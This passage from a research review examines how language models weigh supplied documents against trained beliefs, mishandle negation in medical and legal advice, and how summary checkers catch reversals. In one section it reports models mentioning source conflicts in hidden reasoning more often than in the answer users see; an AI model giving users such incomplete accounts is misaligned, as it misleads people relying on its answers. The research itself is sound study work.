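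The *prior survival rate* is the share of conflicts in which the model keeps its first answer. The *false adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong document's answer, counting only questions it answered correctly without a document. Suppose a model is shown 100 false documents on questions it had answered correctly. If it keeps its answer 30 times, switches to the document's answer 60 times and says something else 10 times, its prior survival rate is 30% and its false adoption rate is 60%. Some papers instead report a *memorization ratio*, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines as kept answers divided by kept plus switched answers. Here that is 30/90, or 33%, because the ratio leaves out the 10 other answers.

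Most of these experiments asked models for the true answer, so they count it as an error when a model adopts a false document's claim. If a user asks what the document recommends, adopting its claim is correct, and a model that sticks to its prior belief misreports the document. High adoption rates therefore show that models are vulnerable to misinformation, but they are also a fairly good sign that models won't reverse a recommendation they are asked to report.

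### From swapped names to medical claims

Early studies seemed to conflict on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the documents. After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, which is evidence against the new one. But Xie and colleagues also found that models stuck to their prior beliefs when they saw evidence for both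 sides, as *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) notes.

*ClashEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models choose the wrong answer when their own answer conflicts with a document's. When GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time. When the document was right and GPT-4o was wrong, it kept its own answer only 4.1% of the time. Claude Opus, a model from the same year, made the first error less often (31.3%) and the second about as often (4.2%).

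FaithEval, also from 2024, tests whether models stick to a supplied text even when the text is absurd. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the benchmark has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts, and some of the contexts contradict common sense. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that in those cases models often answered from common sense instead of from the text.

Jeripity Venkata repeated the basic experiment on newer models with 450 questions, mostly about who made well-known or obscure films and books. Each document was a single sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director. The table shows how often each model gave that wrong answer. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

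| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

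The first column overstates how readily models give up a belief. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so on many questions the model had no correct belief to give up.

Medical questions are closer to official advice. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 questions, many from medical exams. They added one false sentence supporting a wrong option, and the models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. The figure rose to 69.5% when the sentence appeared to come from a guideline, a discharge note or another authority. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning abandoned 65.0%.

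This is evidence against prior belief being the usual cause of reversed health advice. A model that abandons a correct medical answer because of one sentence from a fake guideline seems unlikely to overrule a real guideline very often. But an exam question names no source, whereas a model asked what the NHS recommends may already have been trained on a lot of text about the NHS.

### What decides which answer the model gives

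Models adopt false claims less often when they know the subject well. Jeripity Venkata estimated how well a model knows a fact from the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. When GPT-5.5 had already given its own answer, it switched to the wrong one on 94.6% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.1 false accounts of news events from before and after its training cutoff. It adopted 42.7% of the accounts of earlier events and 92.0% of the accounts of later ones, about which it knew little. Prior belief should therefore cause the most errors in reporting a source's recommendation on subjects with a lot of published material, such as smoking.

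Models override implausible documents more easily than plausible ones. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it consistently across several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

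GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with what it already believed, even when told to answer only from the passage. The same kind of instruction worked every time in Jeripity Venkata's test. The tasks may explain the difference, since Jeripity Venkata's required only copying a name from a sentence, while GPT-5.2's required an explanation and a choice between four options. Reporting a guideline is more like GPT-5.2's task, although few guidelines are as odd as the passage about Phobos.

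Panels that revise a guideline often restate the advice they are replacing, and a model could pick up its old answer from that passage. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024), models updated their answers more reliably with real documents than with artificial ones. But according to Sun and colleagues' account of the results, models were more likely to stick to a wrong belief if it appeared anywhere in the text.

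The instruction had the largest effect. In the last two columns of the table, the document and question are the same, but the rate at which GPT-5.5 gives the document's answer falls from 100% to 6.1%. A warning in the second prompt that the document might contain errors may explain part of that drop. Ordinary questions are less explicit than either prompt. "What does the NHS recommend?" looks like a question about a text, but a model can treat it as a question about the world and answer from memory, which may explain Gemini's error on vaping.

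Asking a model to check its source can make its answers less accurate. Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to judge whether each passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline to answer. The model's false adoption rate on events before the cutoff rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and most of the increase came from questions it had answered correctly without a passage. Apparently the instruction to answer from the passage mattered more than the instruction to check it. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

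A different prompt warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. Across the five models tested on those events, this prompt recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had lost. It would work poorly for someone asking about a new guideline, because it tells the model to rely on what it learned about the old one.

### A guideline that changed direction

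In 2007 NICE recommended graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity, for people with mild or moderate chronic fatigue syndrome. In its 2021 guideline, NICE told clinicians not to offer the therapy. A model trained on text from both periods may have seen far more about the earlier advice. In a test reported in *ARCagent* (2026), Grok-4.20 answered a question about the therapy without any documents and did not mention NICE's prohibition.

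Some evidence suggests that outdated beliefs are common. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked models about laws amended after their training. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, such as "lawful" and "unlawful", and guessing would have scored about 50% on those. Most of the time, the models confidently applied the old law.

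The medical evidence is less clear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's reviewers had changed their verdict, and GPT-4o gave the superseded verdict on 39.4%. But there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would have given the superseded one a third of the time. A better reason to expect outdated beliefs is that the paper found more mentions of older Cochrane reviews than of newer ones in the public training data of the model OLMo 2.

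Suppose a model believes that NICE recommends graded exercise therapy. A user supplies the 2021 guideline, which says "do not offer" the therapy, and asks what NICE recommends. The model may process those words correctly and could quote them if asked. But its answer also depends on what it learned about NICE and the therapy in training. If that training influences the answer more than the guideline does, the model will write that NICE recommends the therapy.

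*Cited but Unused* (2026) changed values in the passages given to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked whether its claims used the new value or one from memory. When the model could produce the original value without the passage, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not. It still followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 values it knew.

A negation error would produce the same false sentence about NICE. To tell the two causes apart, a tester needs documents that agree with the model's prior belief and documents that contradict it, with and without a "not" in each group. The table shows the expected results if the model believes that NICE recommends the therapy.

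| Invented wording | Agrees with the prior? | If prior belief is the cause | If the model ignores "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer graded exercise therapy. | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Do not offer graded exercise therapy. | No | Reversed | Reversed |
| Withhold graded exercise therapy. | No | Reversed | Correct |
| Do not withhold graded exercise therapy. | Yes | Correct | Reversed |

If a model reports "for" with both of the first two wordings, it may have ignored the "not" or ignored the document. To tell these causes apart, the test also needs "withhold", which contradicts the model's prior without using "not", and "do not withhold", which agrees with the prior but contains "not".

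"Do not withhold" is an awkward phrase that a model could misread whatever its prior belief, so the tester should repeat the experiment on a treatment the model already believes should not be given. Most models presumably believe that doctors should not prescribe antibiotics for a cold. "Do not offer antibiotics" then agrees with the prior, and "offer antibiotics" contradicts it. A model that ignores "not" will reverse the first, while a model that relies on its prior will reverse the second. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related control, including both cases in which a guideline update should change the answer and cases in which it should not. This exposes a model that has learned to change its answer whenever it sees an update.

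The largest test on real revisions does not separate the causes in this way. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline for each of 1,709 changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave a clinically correct answer for 91.6%, but fully included the new advice for only 77.9%. A full reversal should count as clinically incorrect, so at most about 8% of its answers can be reversals. The share is probably much lower, because a wrong dose or patient group could also make an answer incorrect.

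The study looked more closely at a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that outdated advice remained in 5.9% of its answers overall, but in 10.7% of those about a change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the overall figure to 4.3%. The model could have copied the old recommendation from the prompt, so even these errors are not clear evidence of prior belief.

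### When the document is wrong

If models always deferred to the document, they would repeat any false claims in it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took clinical trials from the MedEvidence questions and replaced the treatments with things such as heroin, mustard gas or a bowling ball. Nine models overwhelmingly accepted the altered trials and confidently reported the benefits. Even when the researchers told the models to be sceptical, the average increase in "uncertain" answers, compared with the real treatments, was below 13 percentage points for every model.

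The models were asked what the supplied studies showed, so a faithful answer had to report the benefit. Their mistake was reporting it without a warning.

Real documents cause the same problem. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two false answers that faithfully reported their sources, a forum joke and a satirical article. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document that was once correct can also mislead. If a user supplies NICE's 2007 guideline and asks what NICE recommends now, a model that has learned the 2021 guideline should use that instead of the document.

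*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that a model should start from how often documents in that setting are right and then weigh the evidence for its own belief, rather than always favouring one source. When a document and the model disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the model's beliefs on a topic are right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the documents'. If 95% of the documents are right, the odds in favour of the document are (0.95 × 0.10) to (0.05 × 0.90), or about 2 to 1. If the documents are forum posts and only 60% are right, the odds are (0.60 × 0.10) to (0.40 × 0.90), or 1 to 6.

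This method finds the answer more likely to be true, which may differ from NICE's recommendation. When a model reports a recommendation, its memory is useful only for noticing that the document may be forged or out of date.

A model that disagrees with a guideline can attribute each claim to its source. For example, it can write that the panel recommends against a treatment, though other evidence suggests that the treatment works. Each claim is correct if it matches its own source. The model has to choose between the two sources only when it must give a single answer without attribution, as most of these experiments required.

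Current models often don't mention that a source contradicts what they believe. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that supported wrong answers to questions the models reliably got right. When the models had to choose an answer and justify it briefly, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned it noticeably more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would see. Many chat services hide that reasoning by default.

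The researchers also set realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to question. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. As the document's format became more formal, the models were less clear about which claims came from it, which may be a problem for official guidelines.

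A model's own account of its sources is also not fully reliable. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) replaced a model's internal representation of the question while leaving the document and the answer unchanged. This often changed whether the model attributed its answer to the document or to memory. A reader who sees "according to NICE" in an answer still has to check the claim against NICE's text.

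## How models process the word "not"

Even a model with no prior belief about a treatment could reverse advice against it by failing to process the "not". Researchers have suspected this weakness since at least 2020, when Kassner and Schütze argued that training on ordinary text does not teach a model enough about negation. Another study from that year found that BERT, an early language model, mostly ignored negation when filling in a missing word, according to Tan and Blanco's *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) describes two larger tests from 2023. In one, GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation. Larger models could be worse than smaller ones, though training models to follow instructions reduced the problem. In the other test, which used about 400,000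 sentences, models relied on superficial cues. Research from 2026 shows that a "not" nearly always affects a model's calculations, but often too weakly to change its answer.

### Questions with "not" added

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

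The researchers built about 105,000 such pairs from six existing benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They counted only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain the repeated answers. The negated questions were also very easy, since any city except Madrid would be correct. The table shows how often four of the models repeated their answers on the text benchmarks. The averages for the first three models also include two benchmarks of questions about images.

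| Model | Facts from memory (PopQA) | Unfinished sentences (RippleEdits) | Invented families (PhantomWiki) | Invented worlds (SynthWorlds) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 31.8% | 55.2% | 29.9% | 57.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 65.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56.7% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 67.8% | 71.1% |

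GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, but in 98% of the cases that human graders checked, it agreed with most of them on whether the answer was a repeat.

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a typo and answer the question without it. The study has no human answers for comparison. However, all eight models repeated their answers more often when completing sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which are less strange than the questions. Treating "not" as a typo therefore probably explains only some of the repeats.

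The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the probability they gave to its words. One might expect the opposite from a person, for whom being sure that Madrid is the capital makes it easier to rule Madrid out.

The models also tended to reuse certain replacement answers. If a model usually says "Paris" when asked to name a city that is not a given country's capital, it will be right about Spain and wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues found that in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model changed its answer less often when the original answer was its usual replacement than on other questions.

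The link with confidence suggests that models may mishandle "not" most often where it contradicts a strong prior belief. Mishandled negation and prior belief would then together cause some reversals. The test with graded exercise therapy could show this if a model reversed "do not offer graded exercise therapy" more often than its separate errors on "withhold graded exercise therapy" and "do not offer antibiotics for a cold" would predict.

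### How a model replaces its answer

To find out what "not" changes inside a model, Yoon and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran a model on both versions of a question, copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer moved. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from one word's position to another, and units called neurons then adjust the result. In Gemma 3-12B, the model they studied most closely, a successful negation worked roughly like this:

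1. In the early layers, attention heads carry information from "not" to the words that define the type of answer, such as "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, other heads carry it to the end of the question, where the model forms its answer. The resulting change is similar from one question to the next, whatever the original answer was.
3. Some heads then take less information from "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid". Others take more from "the capital of", so the answer is still a city.
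4. Certain neurons raise the score of a particular alternative, such as "Paris".

The third step explains why wrong answers are usually still of the right type. When the models did change their answers, between 87% and 98% of the new ones were. The fourth step explains why the models favour certain answers, since the neurons tend to promote the same few candidates regardless of which answer should be excluded.

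The evidence for the second step is the least general. Subtracting the common change from Gemma's activations restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In a comparison at one chosen layer per model, the same subtraction had almost no effect on Llama 3.1-8B and a small effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

When Gemma repeated its original answer, the same process occurred but was weaker. One important head normally gave about 37% of its attention to words such as "Spain". Under negation this fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it did not. When Yoon and colleagues artificially strengthened the process in the cases where Gemma had repeated its answer, the share of repeated answers fell from 100% to 57.6%, so weak suppression explains only some of the errors.

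A model is more likely to repeat an answer it is confident in, but the reason is still unknown. The paper's own check does not support the explanation that the model recalls such answers more strongly. In all four models tested, the routes that carry information from words such as "Spain" gave the original answer no more support in failures than in successes.

### A shift that is too small

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that the model processes the negation correctly but other parts of the model override it. The researchers gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each pair, they compared each model's scores for two possible next words, one correct for each sentence.

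A model is *accurate* on a sentence if it gives the correct word the higher score. It is *sensitive* to negation if adding the "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong word stays ahead. Suppose a model gives these scores, which are invented:

| Sentence | Score for "bird" | Score for "dog" | Lead of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that can fly is a | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| An animal that cannot fly is a | 7 | 5 | 2 |

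These scores are logarithmic, so the negation has cut the odds of "bird" over "dog" from about 400 to 1 to about 7 to 1. But "bird" is still more likely, and the model will usually write that an animal that cannot fly is a bird. The pair therefore counts as sensitive to negation, but the second sentence counts as wrong.

The real models behaved like this very often. The last column of the table gives their accuracy after an *ablation*, in which the researchers switched off part of the model.

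| Model | Accurate on positive sentences | Accurate on negated sentences | Sensitive to negation | Accurate on negated sentences after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

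A model that guessed between two candidate words would also have an accuracy near 50%, but its sensitivity would be lower. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words that often appear near the negated phrase. For example, "fly" makes "bird" more likely with or without a "not". To test this, they stopped the heads from a certain layer onwards from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on negated sentences rose in every model, by between 8 and 21 percentage points.

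Those gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result for each model. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated sentences wrong. The late heads also help with positive sentences, although the models had already reached most of their accuracy on those by the best layer.

The habit seems to form early in training. Across saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated sentences drops sharply at first, then partly recovers. A model may first learn which words go together and only later learn that "not" can change the answer.

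Zhou and colleagues also disagree with Yoon and colleagues about how successful negation works. They found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B mostly build a representation of the negated idea itself, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They found evidence of this in over 80% of examples, and evidence that the model suppresses the original idea in just over 30%. The test was generous, since one related word among the ten most promoted at any of several layers counted as evidence.

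The difference may come from the questions. "Not gas" leaves very few possibilities, so a model can learn its meaning as a unit, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands, and the model has to choose one. A recommendation resembles the first kind, since telling doctors not to offer a treatment means telling them to withhold it.

### A training remedy

If the change that "not" produces is too small, a developer can train the model to make a larger one. Yoon and colleagues did this with Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which requires a larger change when the model was more confident in its original answer.

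Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 for the ordinary question, a lead of 6. Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 6, which is the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. Doubling the change would give 6 and 8, and tripling it would give 4 and 10. ALiT enlarges the change until an alternative leads by as much as the original answer did, which here means tripling it, and then trains the model to reproduce those scores. If "Madrid" had started at 12 and the change had been the same size, ALiT would have had to quadruple it. A second part of the training penalises any change in the answers to ordinary questions.

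The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B only on the PopQA questions. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new PopQA questions and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. The model's average score on four tests of general ability fell by less than half a point.

Simpler methods had side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of correct alternatives changed about as many answers, but Gemma gave the same few replacements almost every time. Two methods that trained the model away from its original answer changed nearly all of the PopQA answers, but about half of the replacements were the wrong type of thing.

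ALiT helped less when Gemma's top replacement was the original answer, changing 40.2% of answers in those cases and 67.1% in the others. Both figures are well below the overall rates of at least 85%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The method also teaches a model to give a different answer when a question contains "not", which is a different skill from reporting a document that contains "not". Yoon and colleagues did not test whether the trained model summarised negative advice better.

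### Prohibitions read as permission

Official advice often uses the words "should not", and one widely repeated result suggests that models can interpret them as "should". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), 16 models judged proposals about 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and has a chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". They also judged a more complicated version, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store."

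The study counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed with the first proposal or disagreed with one of the others. The table shows endorsement rates across all the dilemmas. The last column gives estimates from human readers who coded a sample of 198 full responses from all the models.

| Proposal | Four small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models | Human coding, all models |
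|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% | 34% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% | 26% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% | 42% |

The small models disagreed with the first proposal 76% of the time and with the second 77% of the time, which the first column counts as 77% endorsement. They rejected about three-quarters of proposals with or without a "not". That is a serious inconsistency, but the models may not have interpreted a ban as permission, because a model that usually answered "disagree" regardless of the proposal would produce the same figures.

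The human coding supports this. Of the 102 responses that the automatic count treated as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and the reasoning in 25 of those 39 opposed the action. Estimated support for the action was lower with "should not" than with "should". Hasan and colleagues nevertheless cite the 77% and 100%, without the correction, as rates at which models endorse prohibited actions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a similar audit, makes the same unsupported inference when it describes disagreement with "They should not rob the store" as effectively endorsing robbery.

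Larger models were also affected. In the robbery dilemma, the automatic count for US commercial models rose from 40% with "should" to 98% with "should not". This result is more reliable than those for the small open models, because the count agreed much better with human coders on US models. But it comes from only one dilemma, and the same models scored 0% on the more complicated version. Across all the dilemmas, the gap between Grok 4.1's highest and lowest endorsement rates was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. Because every model had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before explaining its answer, the test may exaggerate how often models would make this mistake in an ordinary answer.

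Models often favor one answer in yes/no tests. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models whether simple conclusions about probability were correct. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right or on questions where "no" was right, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat chance by this measure, because most leaned heavily towards one answer. Changing the wording of the negation from "Is it incorrect that" to "Is it not correct that" could also alter accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. The second wording can sound like an invitation to agree, so the gap may reflect politeness as much as logic.

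In these tests the model gives its own judgement, as it does in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026). Four open models rated their agreement with policy statements and with rewritten versions, some of which reversed the meaning. Depending on the model and the type of rewrite, up to 27% of the pairs with clear answers were inconsistent. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Someone who asks what the NHS recommends needs the model to report that recommendation, whether or not the model's own opinions are consistent.

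### From questions to documents

Reporting a recommendation is easier than most of these tasks because the "not" is already in the document, and a faithful answer can copy it. The model does not have to recall a fact and then avoid it, or find an alternative. Tan and Blanco cite a 2020 finding that negation made machine translation harder, but current models almost always preserve a sentence's polarity when they translate it.

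By a rough calculation, the repetition rates would greatly overestimate how often summaries get negation wrong. Tan and Blanco cite an estimate that just over 13% of sentences in biomedical papers contain a negation. If a model ignored 37% to 71% of those, it would get 5% to 9% of all sentences wrong for this reason alone. GPT-4 wrongly negated a fact in only 0.43% of sentences in the audited doctors' notes, and 2.5% of sentences in the news summaries contradicted their articles for any reason. The differences between these kinds of text are too small to explain the gap.

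These failures are more relevant when the user's question contains the negation. A user might reasonably ask, "Which treatments does NICE not recommend for chronic fatigue syndrome?", which has the same form as the question about Spain. A model that repeated its answer to the positive question would list the treatments that NICE recommends. This would completely reverse the guideline's advice, even if every treatment listed came from the guideline.

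Giving the model a document does not remove this problem. The people in PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds are invented, so a model has to find the answers in text supplied with the question. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself more often on these two benchmarks than on PopQA, where it answered from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 did so only on SynthWorlds, which has few questions.

CondaQA is the most direct test of negation inside a passage. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) explains that CondaQA's creators took 1,289 Wikipedia passages containing a negation and had people write three edited versions of each. One version rephrases the negated sentence, another changes the scope of the negation, and the third removes the negation. A model that reads the passage properly should keep its answer after the first edit, and change it after the other two if the correct answer has changed.

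Llama 3.2-3B, the largest model that Tan and Blanco tested, did not do this reliably. It answered correctly for both the original passage and a rephrased version 62.5% of the time, but for both the original and a version with changed scope only 30.1%. The figure was slightly lower when the negation was removed. The model also scored lower on passages with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable" or "careless" (56.4%), than on those with single negative words, such as "not" and "without" (60.5%). A guideline that calls a treatment "inadvisable" could therefore be a little riskier than one that says "do not offer".

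Small models are also worse at checking negated text. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well Llama-3-8B detected hallucinations when given two worked examples. On one set of texts, its accuracy fell from 74% to 51% after the researchers negated them. These models are far weaker than those behind public assistants in 2026, so the results are mainly a warning about small models that run on a phone or a hospital's own computers.

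Newer tests of instructions suggest that negative wording makes models less precise without making them do the opposite. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked eleven models for answers of an exact length. They hit the target 49.5% of the time with positive wording and 39.0% with negative wording. Their average miss grew only from 0.71 to 1.00 words, so their answers stayed close to the requested length. Instructions built on "avoid", "except" or "other than", such as "Use no word count except" followed by the number, lowered the success rate more, by 12 to 31 percentage points.

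Exceptions introduced by "unless" are closer to the conditions in official advice. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models the full text of a set of rules and the details of an applicant, and asked whether the applicant was eligible. The leading models made no mistakes on two sections of real UK citizenship rules with one or two layers of exceptions. The researchers then wrote a law for spacecraft crews with three layers:

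- Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence, unless they are 60 or older.
- The exemption for age does not apply to orbital missions.
- Pilots with at least 1,000 flight hours are exempt in every case.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. It rejected a 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no licence every time, although the last rule exempts that pilot. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, all 70 answers were wrong. The model had applied the general rule to people covered by an exception, which is how a lost condition reverses advice. GPT-5.4 made no errors on these cases. Telling a model to consider each exemption separately cut its accuracy from 90% to 65%, because it began to accept ineligible people.

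By April, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on only 1.5% of the cases, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues consider the unannounced change a problem, because a company that tested the model in March could not rely on those test results a month later. They work for Aethis, which sells software that applies such rules without a language model, so they have a commercial reason to stress that language models are unreliable. Most recommendations also have fewer layers than these rules. The aspirin advice, for example, has no exceptions to its exceptions.

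Researchers have studied double negatives such as "do not withhold" less than single ones. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit words such as "not", and Elkins and Chun list negations inside other negations as a subject for later work. A model that can copy "do not withhold splints" from a guideline might still make a mistake when turning it into plain advice, because it must then combine two reversals.

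## Whether automatic checkers catch a reversal

Developers often use an automatic checker instead of checking every model-written summary by hand. A checker can miss a reversal or raise a false alarm by flagging a faithful sentence, such as "NICE tells clinicians not to offer graded exercise therapy". Researchers count misses by planting reversals in correct summaries, and count false alarms by rewording summaries without changing the meaning. Most older checkers did badly on at least one of these tests, and they usually missed more reversals than wrong names.

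### Word overlap and similarity

The simplest automatic scores count the words a summary shares with another text. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BLEU works similarly. "The committee does recommend splints" and "the committee does not recommend splints" differ by one word, so these scores hardly distinguish them.

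BERTScore allows for different wording. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, then pairs words with similar numbers, so "suggests" can match "recommends". But "increased" can also match "decreased", because opposites appear in similar contexts. The same problem may have reversed the search query about microalbuminuria.

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) planted errors in 500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and scored each summary against its article. Some of the errors were true reversals, in which software negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its antonym. Others were wrong names and pronouns. The table gives average scores for summaries in which the software tried to plant three errors each. FEQA is a question-answering metric.

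| Summary | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | FEQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.32 | 83.76 | 27.87 |
| With negations and antonyms | 9.55 | 83.26 | 26.06 |
| With wrong names and pronouns | 9.10 | 83.21 | 15.81 |
| Unrelated to the article | 4.94 | 80.08 | 1.18 |

ROUGE-L rose when the summaries became false, probably because negating a verb adds common words such as "did" and "not", which also occur somewhere in a long article. BERTScore fell by only 0.5 points, about a seventh of the 3.7-point drop for an unrelated summary.

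High overlap with the source can even be a sign of error. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested detectors that need little computing power on answers, dialogue and summaries, some of them deliberately falsified using ChatGPT. The false answers and dialogue tended to overlap more with the source than the true ones, so the researchers treated high overlap as evidence of an error. On summaries, neither ROUGE-L nor BERTScore did much better than chance.

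### Entailment checkers

Entailment checkers use natural language inference (NLI) to test whether a source supports a statement. FactCC's developers trained it on artificial examples, paraphrasing correct sentences to make faithful ones and negating sentences or swapping names and numbers to make false ones. AlignScore was trained on NLI, question-answering and summarisation tasks. MiniCheck, like FactCC, was trained on artificial errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small version of MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

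SummaC is the easiest to follow by hand. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, noticed that NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and do badly when the premise is a whole document. In one of their examples, a model gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. SummaC's zero-shot version, which needs no extra training, works as follows:

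1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. For every pair, have an NLI model estimate the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest probability.
4. Average these highest probabilities.

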